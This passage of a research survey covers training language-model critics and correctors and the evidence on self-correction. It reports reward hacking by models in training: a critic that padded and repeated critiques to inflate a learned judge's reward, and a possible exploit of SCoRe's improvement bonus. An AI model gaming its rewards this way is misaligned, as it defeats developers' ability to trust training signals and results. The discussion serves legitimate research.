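It can also make the revisions less useful as training data. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small model on its own rewritten solutions, which it normally writes after seeing both a critique and the reference answer. Removing the answer lowered the model's average accuracy by 0.85 points, while removing the critique lowered it by 5.90. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the model learning, when given only the answer, to state answers without correcting its reasoning.

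Xie and colleagues prompt the critic not to give direct solutions, but their reward doesn't enforce this. Tang and colleagues filter out critiques that might leak the solution, but only from the supervised fine-tuning examples.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor for students and includes a ban on giving away the solution in the reward. A judge rejects a conversation if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. These rules also apply to hints phrased as questions.

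It is harder to decide how much of the solution a critique should reveal when the critic is reviewing code. Another critique in Xie and colleagues' paper concerns a problem about numbers arranged in a circle. The program receives only a record of which neighbours are equal and which differ, and must decide whether any set of numbers could fit that record. The critic recommends grouping positions linked by equality, then checking that no two neighbours recorded as different are in the same group. These steps form a complete algorithm, which a programmer would welcome even though a strict tutor would withhold it.

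Outright leaks may be uncommon when the critic has no incentive to solve the problem. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a language-model judge found leaked information in no more than 5% of replies from the models giving feedback. Leaks were rarer when those models hadn't seen the answer or a reference solution.

### Gaming a learned judge

Unit tests are hard to exploit, but a critic can learn to exploit a judge that is itself a model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives two examples from training a model that writes critiques before choosing between answers. When the reward was the share of a human critique's points that the model also made, the model learned to write too many critiques. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to measures that should penalise irrelevant points, but late in training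 the model began repeating identical critiques, which again raised the reward while its choices between answers became less accurate. They then told the judge to check for repetition first.

Those rewards measured how closely the critiques resembled human ones. A reward based on revisions is harder to game by padding the critique, because padding raises the reward only if it makes the revised answer look better. But the critic could still learn to request changes that the judge scores highly, such as extra length or a more confident tone, whether or not they improve the answer. TAISCORE instructs the judge to penalise unnecessary length.

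A second judge can reveal some of these problems. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither judge had scored as a tie. But they made this check with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether the judges still agree after a critic has trained for thousands of steps on rewards from one of them.

The RCO paper compares several judges for training the critic. PairRM, the least accurate at predicting preferences, produced the worst critic, but the most accurate judge didn't produce the best one. Letting the critic judge the revisions itself worked about as well as using a stronger model.

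### Imitation without a reward

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids reward gaming by using only supervised fine-tuning, on data written by GPT-5. For each answer to a reasoning question, GPT-5 wrote grading criteria specific to that answer, then gave a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer for each criterion. For example, the reason might be that the solution overlooks a constraint, and the suggested edit would specify where to add the missing step. Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score, which left about 1.2 million for training. They trained one model to write the criteria and another to produce everything else.

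GPT-5 also judged the results, rating 73.17% of the rewritten answers better than the originals on the criterion in question, 20.11% unchanged and 6.72% worse. Before training, the same 7B model improved 69.49% of answers and made 10.76% worse.

Some larger models did as well without this training. Ministral-3-14B improved 73.79% of answers, and Qwen2.5-32B made only 4.32% of them worse. An answer can score better on one criterion without becoming correct, so these figures aren't comparable with fix and break rates.

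Training critics by imitation did little to improve revisions in experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, but those critics had to guide a separate generator. CriticGen writes the new answer itself and learns from both the critiques and the rewrites that GPT-5 produces. Du and colleagues didn't compare CriticGen with a critic trained on a revision reward.

One experiment tested whether a model that writes its own revisions benefits from critiquing first. A 4B version improved 73.54% of answers when it learned to write a score, reason and suggestion before the new answer, and 62.35% when it learned only to rewrite. It improved 60.48% when only the reason was left out, and 61.57% when only the suggestion was left out. Critiquing first therefore helped this model only when it learned to write both the reason and the suggestion.

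## Models trained to write the correction themselves

CriticGen writes a critique before it writes the new answer. A developer can also skip the critique and train a model to turn a flawed answer directly into a better one. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small, separate model that rewrites the generator's answers.

### Aligner

Each training example for Aligner has a question x, an original answer y<sub>o</sub> and a corrected answer y<sub>c</sub>. Several open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised them according to principles about being helpful, harmless and honest. Supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples minimises this loss:

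loss = −log μ(y<sub>c</sub> | y<sub>o</sub>, x)

Here μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer. The loss doesn't involve the generator's probabilities, so developers can train a corrector once and attach it to many generators, including ones whose weights they can't access.

When an original answer already followed the principles, Ji and colleagues kept it as the target. They also began with a warm-up phase in which every target was a copy of the original answer, before training on corrections. A good correction keeps most of the original text, so a model that can already copy only has to learn what to change. A corrector trained only on flawed answers might also learn to change every answer, which would raise its break rate. The warm-up improved the final results, although the researchers couldn't determine how much copying was best.

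They tested correctors of three sizes with 11 generators. The table shows the improvements they reported for the 7-billion-parameter corrector, in percent. The helpfulness and harmlessness columns each show the average result across two sets of safety-related questions.

| Generator | Reasoning about dialogues | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 78.7 | 36.6 | 58.9 | 11.8 |
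| Llama2-70B-Chat | 70.1 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Claude 2 | 10.4 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 26.9 | −1.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 55.2 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, but that is the average for two other tests, empathy and reasoning about dialogues.

A small corrector could make GPT-4's answers less harmful but not more truthful. This is plausible because making a risky answer safer takes less knowledge than correcting GPT-4's factual errors. When GPT-4 critiqued and revised its own answers instead, helpfulness improved by 26.6%, more than with Aligner, but harmlessness improved by 15.3%, less than with Aligner.

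A follow-up method, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time, copying it if it is right and rewriting it if not.

### Separate models for feedback and editing

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) split correction between two models. One writes feedback on an answer, and the other uses that feedback to edit the answer.

More than 7,000 annotators, who weren't allowed to use language models, wrote the feedback and edits in the training data. Three to five of them each wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on every answer, and the researchers kept the three pieces that agreed most about how helpful the answer was. A separate group then edited the answers to follow the feedback, skipping those that most of the first group had called perfect and those so poor that they needed a complete rewrite. The final training sets had 81,642 answers with feedback and 14,461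 edited answers.

After supervised fine-tuning, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback clearly asked for changes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the loss encouraged this, because human editors keep most of an answer's wording and a model that copies the answer therefore predicts most of the words correctly. Aligner's warm-up, by contrast, teaches copying deliberately.

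The researchers used preference labels to stop the edit model from returning answers unchanged. They paired each good edit with an unchanged copy of the answer, and also with an edit that ignored the feedback, a common fault in the annotators' early work. They then fitted a reward model to these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the edit model no longer returned unchanged copies.

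When the system is in use, the feedback model writes ten comments on an answer. The system discards any that call the answer perfect and passes up to three of the rest to the edit model. On Arena Hard, an automatically judged benchmark of difficult requests, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger generator, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points on each score.

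The system can also use a third model to select the best of several edited answers. With eight drafts from Nemotron and 16 useful comments on each, the system scored 91.0. Best-of-16 selection without editing scored 88.5 with a similar amount of compute. Replacing the original selector with a newer one raised the system's score to 92.7, slightly above DeepSeek R1's 92.3 at the time. Wang and colleagues don't report best-of-16 with the newer selector, so the 2.5-point lead with the original selector is the better estimate of what editing contributed.

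People compared the system's answers with Nemotron's unedited ones on 44 prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, the unedited answer on 7 and neither on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

The edited answers were also good training data. Llama-3.3-70B scored 88.8 on Arena Hard after it was trained to imitate them, without any feedback or editing when it was tested. Part of that gain must come from the drafts, because Nemotron, which wrote them, was already much stronger than Llama. But Nemotron also improved, from 85.0 to 88.4, after training on edited versions of its own answers.

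### Early attempts at self-correction

A developer can avoid running extra models by having the generator correct itself. Several studies in 2023 reported that this improved reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Those studies never revised a right answer, so their break rate was zero by design.

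Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows accuracy with and without the answer key. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised using the answer key | After two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
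| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking GPT-3.5 to reconsider pushed it towards one of them.

Some other apparent gains came from weak first prompts. One study asked a model to write text using a list of given concepts, but mentioned only at the revision stage that the text had to include all of them. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, revision raised the model's score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

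"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also compared revision with generating the same number of independent responses. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated each other's solutions reached 83.0% accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, using nine responses per problem. Taking the most common answer from nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### Why imitating corrections failed

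These models had little or no training in revising their own answers. The obvious remedy is to train them to imitate examples of successful revisions. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH benchmark before developing their method, SCoRe.

They built one dataset from the model's successful revisions and another by pairing its wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also made a version of each that included examples where both answers were right. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

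| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
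| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

One reason imitation failed is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As training on the paired answers went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The same happened with code. A model trained on pairs repaired another model's programs almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%), but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

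The other reason is that the model may learn to change nothing. When the paired data included examples where both the first and second answers were right, the model stopped making any harmful changes, but it also stopped making useful ones. Such examples don't always have this effect, since Aligner learned to make corrections even though its training set includes answers that need none. But Aligner corrects other models' answers, many of which have obvious faults.

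Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves the first problem but not the second, because a model can earn the full reward on its training problems by getting the first answer right and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved the first and second answers without widening the gap between them.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

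SCoRe therefore trains in two stages, which maximise:

- Stage 1: r<sub>second</sub> − β<sub>2</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>(first answer)
- Stage 2: r<sub>first</sub> + r<sub>second</sub> + α (r<sub>second</sub> − r<sub>first</sub>) − β<sub>1</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>(both answers)

Each r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In stage 1, a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the second. A weaker penalty also applies to both answers. Stage 2 trains both answers and adds a bonus for improvement, with α ideally above 1.

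If α is 2, the total rewards before the penalty are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

A model could exploit the bonus by getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it, which earns more reward than being right twice. First answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened.

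SCoRe's revisions raised accuracy by 4.4 points, while the original model's revisions lowered it by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Removing stage 1 halved the gain from revision to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6.

SCoRe's second answers were only 2.6 points more accurate than single answers from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 61.8%. The benefit was larger on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% after SCoRe training, compared with a rise from 53.7% to 56.7% before training. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one revision, so further rounds may help less.

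### Self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering and often check their work as they go. They have a better record than the models of 2023, but the size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models notice an error more easily in someone else's work. He put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. His measure is:

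blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, so the models were often able to correct themselves but didn't do so unprompted. DeepSeek-V3, for example, recovered from 57% of errors in its own replies, or 90% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, recovered from 91% without the added word.

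Tsui attributes the difference to training data. At least half the examples in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain no words such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though fewer than 2% of those examples were about mathematics.

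Most of the errors in these tests were planted, which makes self-correction look easier to trigger than it is. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Every answer in the benchmark starts with an error, so the results don't show how often adding "Wait" would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Reasoning models seldom change an answer after reaching it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every point in a chain of thought where a model arrived at a possible answer. In eight reasoning models working on mathematics, over 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Training on examples with more checking improved accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly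 all of that gain came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues didn't count mistakes that a model fixed before its first answer, so their results are consistent with Tsui's.

Self-correction also helped little on open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays and legal questions, and counted an answer as a success only if it met every item on a checklist.

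| Model | First answer | After four revisions, no feedback | After four revisions, told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the whole checklist but not told which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make the changes but can't identify which ones are needed. The checklists may exaggerate this, since the researchers wrote many of them from reference answers and an item could reveal part of the solution. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

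In 2026, revision still lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang tested, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. When instructions pushed models harder to change their answers on that benchmark, the models replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found more consistent gains where answers are easy to verify.

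Stronger models may make errors that are harder for them to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its wrong answers to mathematics problems, while a DeepSeek model fixed only 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model got just 6% of 500 problems wrong, so its rate comes from about 5 corrections out of 30.

Systems for writing mathematical proofs make self-correction more reliable by checking each attempt many times. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a model to verify proofs and using that ability to improve the proofs it writes. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a procedure adapted from this work:

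1. The model writes several solutions.
2. It checks each one several times, scoring it 0 for a major error, 0.5 for minor issues and 1 if correct, and averages the scores.
3. It revises the best solutions using the feedback from their lowest-scoring checks.
4. It scores the revisions and adds them to the pool, then repeats step 3 until a solution has a perfect score or it reaches a set limit.
5. It returns the solution with the highest score.

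The original solutions stay in the pool, so a bad revision replaces a good solution only if the checks wrongly score it higher. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), mathematical agents increasingly work by repeatedly writing, critiquing and revising proofs.

### Correcting the answer or advising the generator

A separate corrector makes the changes itself, whereas a critic that only gives advice relies on the generator to apply it, even if the critic was rewarded in training for successful revisions. *Feedback Friction* tested this reliance by giving the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and any available worked solution. The critic explained what was wrong without revealing the answer, and the generator had up to ten chances to revise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still left some problems unsolved. Another model attributed 65% to 100% of those failures, depending on the test, to Claude not following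 clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

A corrector with an answer key could write the right answer directly, but correctors don't normally have one, so they have to work out the answer themselves. A critic can be useful with less knowledge. For example, it can show that a program fails on a particular input and leave the generator to fix it. This difference matters most when the generator is more capable than the model reviewing it, as when Aligner failed to make GPT-4 more truthful.

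Wang and colleagues compared the two designs directly by giving the same feedback model's comments either to the trained edit model or to Nemotron, which had written the answers. The table also includes an edit model that saw no feedback. That model was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the fair comparison is with the row above it. AlpacaEval's prompts are easier than Arena Hard's.

| Who revises Nemotron's answer | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
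|---|---|---|
| No revision | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron, with feedback | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Edit model, with feedback | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Edit model without reinforcement learning, with feedback | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edit model without reinforcement learning, no feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |

The trained editor did better on hard prompts and worse on easy ones. Feedback helped only on hard prompts. Each Arena Hard score has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so those scores are too close together to be sure of either result on that benchmark.

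The designs also differ in what a person can check. A programmer can test in a minute CriticGPT's claim that a directory with a similar name gets past the path check in the file-opening function. If a corrector returns only a new function, the programmer can compare the two versions to see what changed, but has to work out why it changed and whether the new version is right. If the corrector missed the symbolic links, nothing in its output draws attention to them.

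When a system writes feedback and then edits the answer, a person can check both the feedback and the edit. Wang and colleagues suggest that users could choose which comments the edit model should act on. Users would still have to check that the edit followed those comments and didn't introduce a mistake elsewhere.

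## Whether good ranking brings good correction

A critic that gives advice or a corrector that rewrites answers helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones should help, but how much depends on how often the generator's first answers are right.

### The arithmetic of revision

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with a simple probability model in which every answer is either right or wrong. Each round turns a wrong answer right with probability f, the fix rate, and a right answer wrong with probability b, the break rate. If a share p of the answers start out right, one revision gives an accuracy of:

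p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

With further rounds, accuracy tends towards f / (f + b), where fixes and breaks cancel out.

In the paper's example of a strong critic, the generator is right 10% of the time. Each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f = 0.3 and makes a right answer wrong with probability b = 0.1. One revision raises accuracy to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. A second raises it to about 0.52, and later ones bring it closer to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

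Instead of revising, a system could draw fresh answers and have a judge pick one. A perfect judge succeeds whenever at least one answer is right, so it would succeed 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 57% of the time with eight answers and 77% of the time with 14. A round of revision needs a critique as well as a new answer, so a fair comparison counts every output:

| Outputs used | Accuracy after revising | Perfect judge, fresh answers only |
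|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 52% | 41% |
| 9 | 67% | 61% |
| 13 | 72% | 75% |
| 17 | 74% | 83% |

Revision does better at first, but the perfect judge overtakes it because revision can't exceed 75%. When the two are combined, a perfect judge choosing from an answer and seven successive revisions would find a right one 93% of the time, compared with 79% when choosing from 15 fresh answers, which take the same number of outputs.

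Real judges do much worse. The better of the two judges in Xie and colleagues' simulations accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of fresh answers are right, picking at random from the answers it accepts succeeds 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 28% of the time, however many answers the generator writes. To reach 75% this way, a judge would have to be 27 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. In the simulations, a strong critic with a weak judge could therefore outperform a stronger judge with no critic.

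### Why strong generators need good discrimination

If the same critic works with a generator that is right 90% of the time, one revision lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and further rounds lower it towards the same 0.75. So f / (f + b) is also the starting accuracy above which revision does harm, which is Reitich's condition in another form.

It helps to split each rate in two. If the generator revises only the answers that the critic flags as wrong, then:

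- f = (share of wrong answers flagged) × (share of those that the revision fixes)
- b = (share of right answers flagged) × (share of those that the revision breaks)

For example, f is 0.3 and b is 0.1 if the critic flags 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, and revision changes 40% of each from wrong to right or right to wrong. The critic could then improve in either of two ways:

| Critic | Generator starts at 10% | Generator starts at 90% |
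|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 84% |
| Flags only 5% of right answers | 37% | 91% |
| Its advice fixes every wrong answer it flags | 77% | 89% |

Better advice more than doubles the weak generator's final accuracy, while fewer false alarms add less than a point. For the strong generator, even advice that always works isn't enough to make revision worthwhile, because the critic still flags a quarter of the right answers. Correcting a strong generator therefore requires good discrimination between right and wrong answers, though the generator can supply some of it by ignoring false alarms.

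GPT-4o's critiques of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs had this mixed effect. The table shows fix and break rates, calculated from Xie and colleagues' figures, for five rounds on their hardest and easiest benchmarks.

| | CodeContests | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 7.88% | 77.83% |
| Fix rate | 7.6% | 19.6% |
| Break rate | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy after five rounds | 12.48% | 74.60% |

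Both rates were better on MBPP+ than on CodeContests, yet accuracy fell on MBPP+ and rose on CodeContests. The critic trained with CTRL, Xie and colleagues' method, fixed only 14.6% of the wrong programs on MBPP+, fewer than GPT-4o did. But it broke only 3.1% of the right ones, so accuracy rose slightly, to 78.68%.

The model's main simplification is that f and b stay the same in every round. In its first round on CodeContests, CTRL's critic had a fix rate of 5.1% and a break rate of 10.8%. At those rates, accuracy would have reached 22.0% after five rounds, but it reached only 16.24%. The programs that were still wrong after the first round were probably harder to fix. Revision also stops once the critic approves a program, which leaves some wrong programs as they are.

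### Revising or choosing, at similar cost

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared several ways of improving a summary:

- write eight fresh summaries and keep the one with the best verdict score
- write eight direct revisions of one summary and keep the one with the best verdict score
- write several critiques, keep the one that the model rates most helpful, and revise once with it in view

A revision replaced the original only if the verdict score favoured it, and people then compared the result with the original. Critique-guided revision did about as well as choosing among fresh summaries with roughly the same computation. It beat a single direct revision only when the model selected the best of several critiques. Choosing among direct revisions looked strongest, but the results were noisy.

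All three methods depend on the model's ability to rank its own outputs, which seems to have helped more in choosing among revised summaries than among critiques. Saunders and colleagues were mildly surprised that revisions could compete with fresh summaries, since a revision sometimes starts from a poor answer. They speculated that with enough computation a mixture of revising and starting again would be best, as it is in the probability model with a perfect judge.

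Later results with trained critics favour revision more clearly. Xi and colleagues compared K rounds of answer, critique and revision with 3K fresh answers, taking the most common final answer in each case. On mathematics problems, the K rounds were more accurate, and their accuracy kept rising for longer as K increased. This makes sense because sampling more answers can't help a majority vote when the generator's most common answer is wrong, but a good critique can change which answer is most common. NVIDIA's feedback and edit models likewise beat best-of-16 selection by 2.5 points with similar computation.

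But a majority vote is a weaker baseline than a good judge. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that Xi and colleagues' critics had not trained on, Qwen2.5-7B was right 19.4% of the time with a single answer and 21.4% after a critique-guided revision. At least one of ten fresh answers was right on 39.8% of the problems, so a perfect judge choosing among them would have gained about 20 points, compared with 2 from revision. With critiques and revisions, at least one of ten attempts was right on 43.0%. Much of the possible gain on these problems therefore lies in recognising right answers that the generator already writes.

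### Evidence that the skills separate

CTRL's two training stages had different effects on discrimination and correction. The table shows the critic's verdict score on CodeContests and the accuracy of the programs after one revision.

| Critic | Verdict score | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 8.36% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 11.76% |

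Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in the critic's verdicts, while reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement in the revisions. The critic learned to identify failing programs by fine-tuning on critiques written with access to test results, but nobody had checked whether those critiques led to working programs.

The verdict score, however, averages two F1 scores, one for programs that pass their tests and one for programs that fail. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100. For every critic, Xie and colleagues' table lists an F1 above 88 for passing programs and below 46 for failing ones. This can't be right for the programs in the revision experiment, about 92% of which fail, so the two labels are probably swapped.

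If so, reinforcement learning raised the F1 for passing programs from 41.3 to 45.0 and lowered the F1 for failing ones from 95.5 to 93.2. Recognising correct programs more reliably would help explain why the critic broke far fewer of them after reinforcement learning. The two skills may then have been less separate than they appear from the average.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple puzzles, with the first mistake, if any, marked. In one solution, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" in the fourth step while sorting four words alphabetically. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the step with the first mistake,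 or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.87% of the time.

In the correction test, PaLM 2 was told where its mistake was, but not what was wrong. The model kept the earlier steps, rewrote the faulty step until it differed from the original, and continued from there. As a control, the model also restarted from a random step.

| Task | PaLM 2's best accuracy at finding the mistake | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location |
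|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 16.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 55.7% | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 38.0% | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 23.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Matching brackets | 17.9% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the mistake's location raised the fix rate to 1.7 to 3.5 times that of a random restart. PaLM 2 could therefore repair many mistakes that it couldn't reliably find. It still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected on every task, so finding the mistake wasn't the only obstacle.

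Correction made some right answers wrong even when it used the mistake's true location, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer. These break rates are imprecise because most tasks had only 45 right answers, but Tyen and colleagues point out how much they matter. On the shuffled objects task, this procedure would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

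They also simulated less reliable critics by sometimes giving PaLM 2 the wrong error location. On most tasks, the fix rate exceeded the break rate once 60% to 70% of the locations were right. None of the models located errors that accurately overall in 2023. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate errors in students' math solutions, even when given a reference solution.

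Good error detection doesn't guarantee many fixes either. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers to detect errors from the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B. On word problems that need only addition, the classifiers predicted with more than 80% accuracy whether the model was about to get a step wrong. But the model still had to correct the arithmetic itself. When it redid only the flagged steps, it fixed at most 11% of the wrong steps and broke none of the right ones.

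Training a model to judge can also improve its own answers without making it a useful judge of those answers. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models to write programs, but replaced 20% of the problems with a task in which the model reads another model's program and earns a reward for correctly judging whether it works. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

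| Training | LiveCodeBench | Average of coding benchmarks | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Writing programs only | 56.6 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| 80% writing, 20% judging | 59.0 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| Judging only | 56.6 | 44.5 | – |

Ruan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench to choose which checkpoint to report, so their scores on it are probably somewhat inflated. The mixed training also did better on the logic puzzles, which they did not use to choose the checkpoint.

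Ruan and colleagues then tried using the trained model to rank its own programs. The model wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each program, and the system chose the program that the most critiques judged correct. This brought no improvement. They attribute the failure to the model seeing only the finished program and not the reasoning that led to it. They argue that practice at judging makes the model reason more thoroughly before it answers, which doesn't help once the answer is complete.

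Two features of the training may also have contributed. It counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so the training did little to teach the model to catch a program that fails on one rare input. It also rewarded verdicts on single programs, which a model can improve partly by recognising which problems are hard. Saunders and colleagues note that this doesn't help a model choose between answers to the same question, which is partly why they measured discrimination by best-of-two selection.

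People's rankings of critiques also don't reliably predict the quality of the revisions that follow. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, people compared critics trained with RCO, which rewards successful revisions, with critics trained on preferences between critiques. They preferred the RCO critiques by only 38.0% to 29.5%, but preferred the resulting revisions by 47.5% to 27.0%. The preference-trained critics often analysed an answer at greater length but gave vaguer suggestions.

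### Evidence that the skills support each other

In the same experiments, RCO's critics also got better at ranking. They were not trained to choose between two answers, but they improved on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. Guessing scores 50 on this benchmark.

| Base model | Before training | Trained on preferences between critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
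| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 59.5 | 55.8 | 67.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 62.0 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.7 | 65.6 | 77.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 61.9 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| UltraCM-13B | 67.8 | 71.0 | 71.9 |

All five models gained 4 to 8 points, and the trained 8B model scored slightly higher than the untrained Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 77.1. Training on preferences between critiques made two of the five models worse at ranking answers.

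RCO's reward comes from a ranking judge, however, so a critic may learn that judge's preferences and apply them on RewardBench. CTRL avoids this problem because its reward comes from unit tests. Its critic chose the better of two GPT-4o answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark that covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. That was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, although the critic was trained only on programming.

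Critiques can also improve ranking directly. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models a written critique of each answer before they scored it. High-quality critiques made the scores more accurate and reduced the number of human labels needed. Critic-RM, another method from 2024, also improved accuracy by training a reward model to write critiques as well as scores. But Xie and colleagues note that these critiques are mainly a by-product of the scoring and aren't meant to guide revision.

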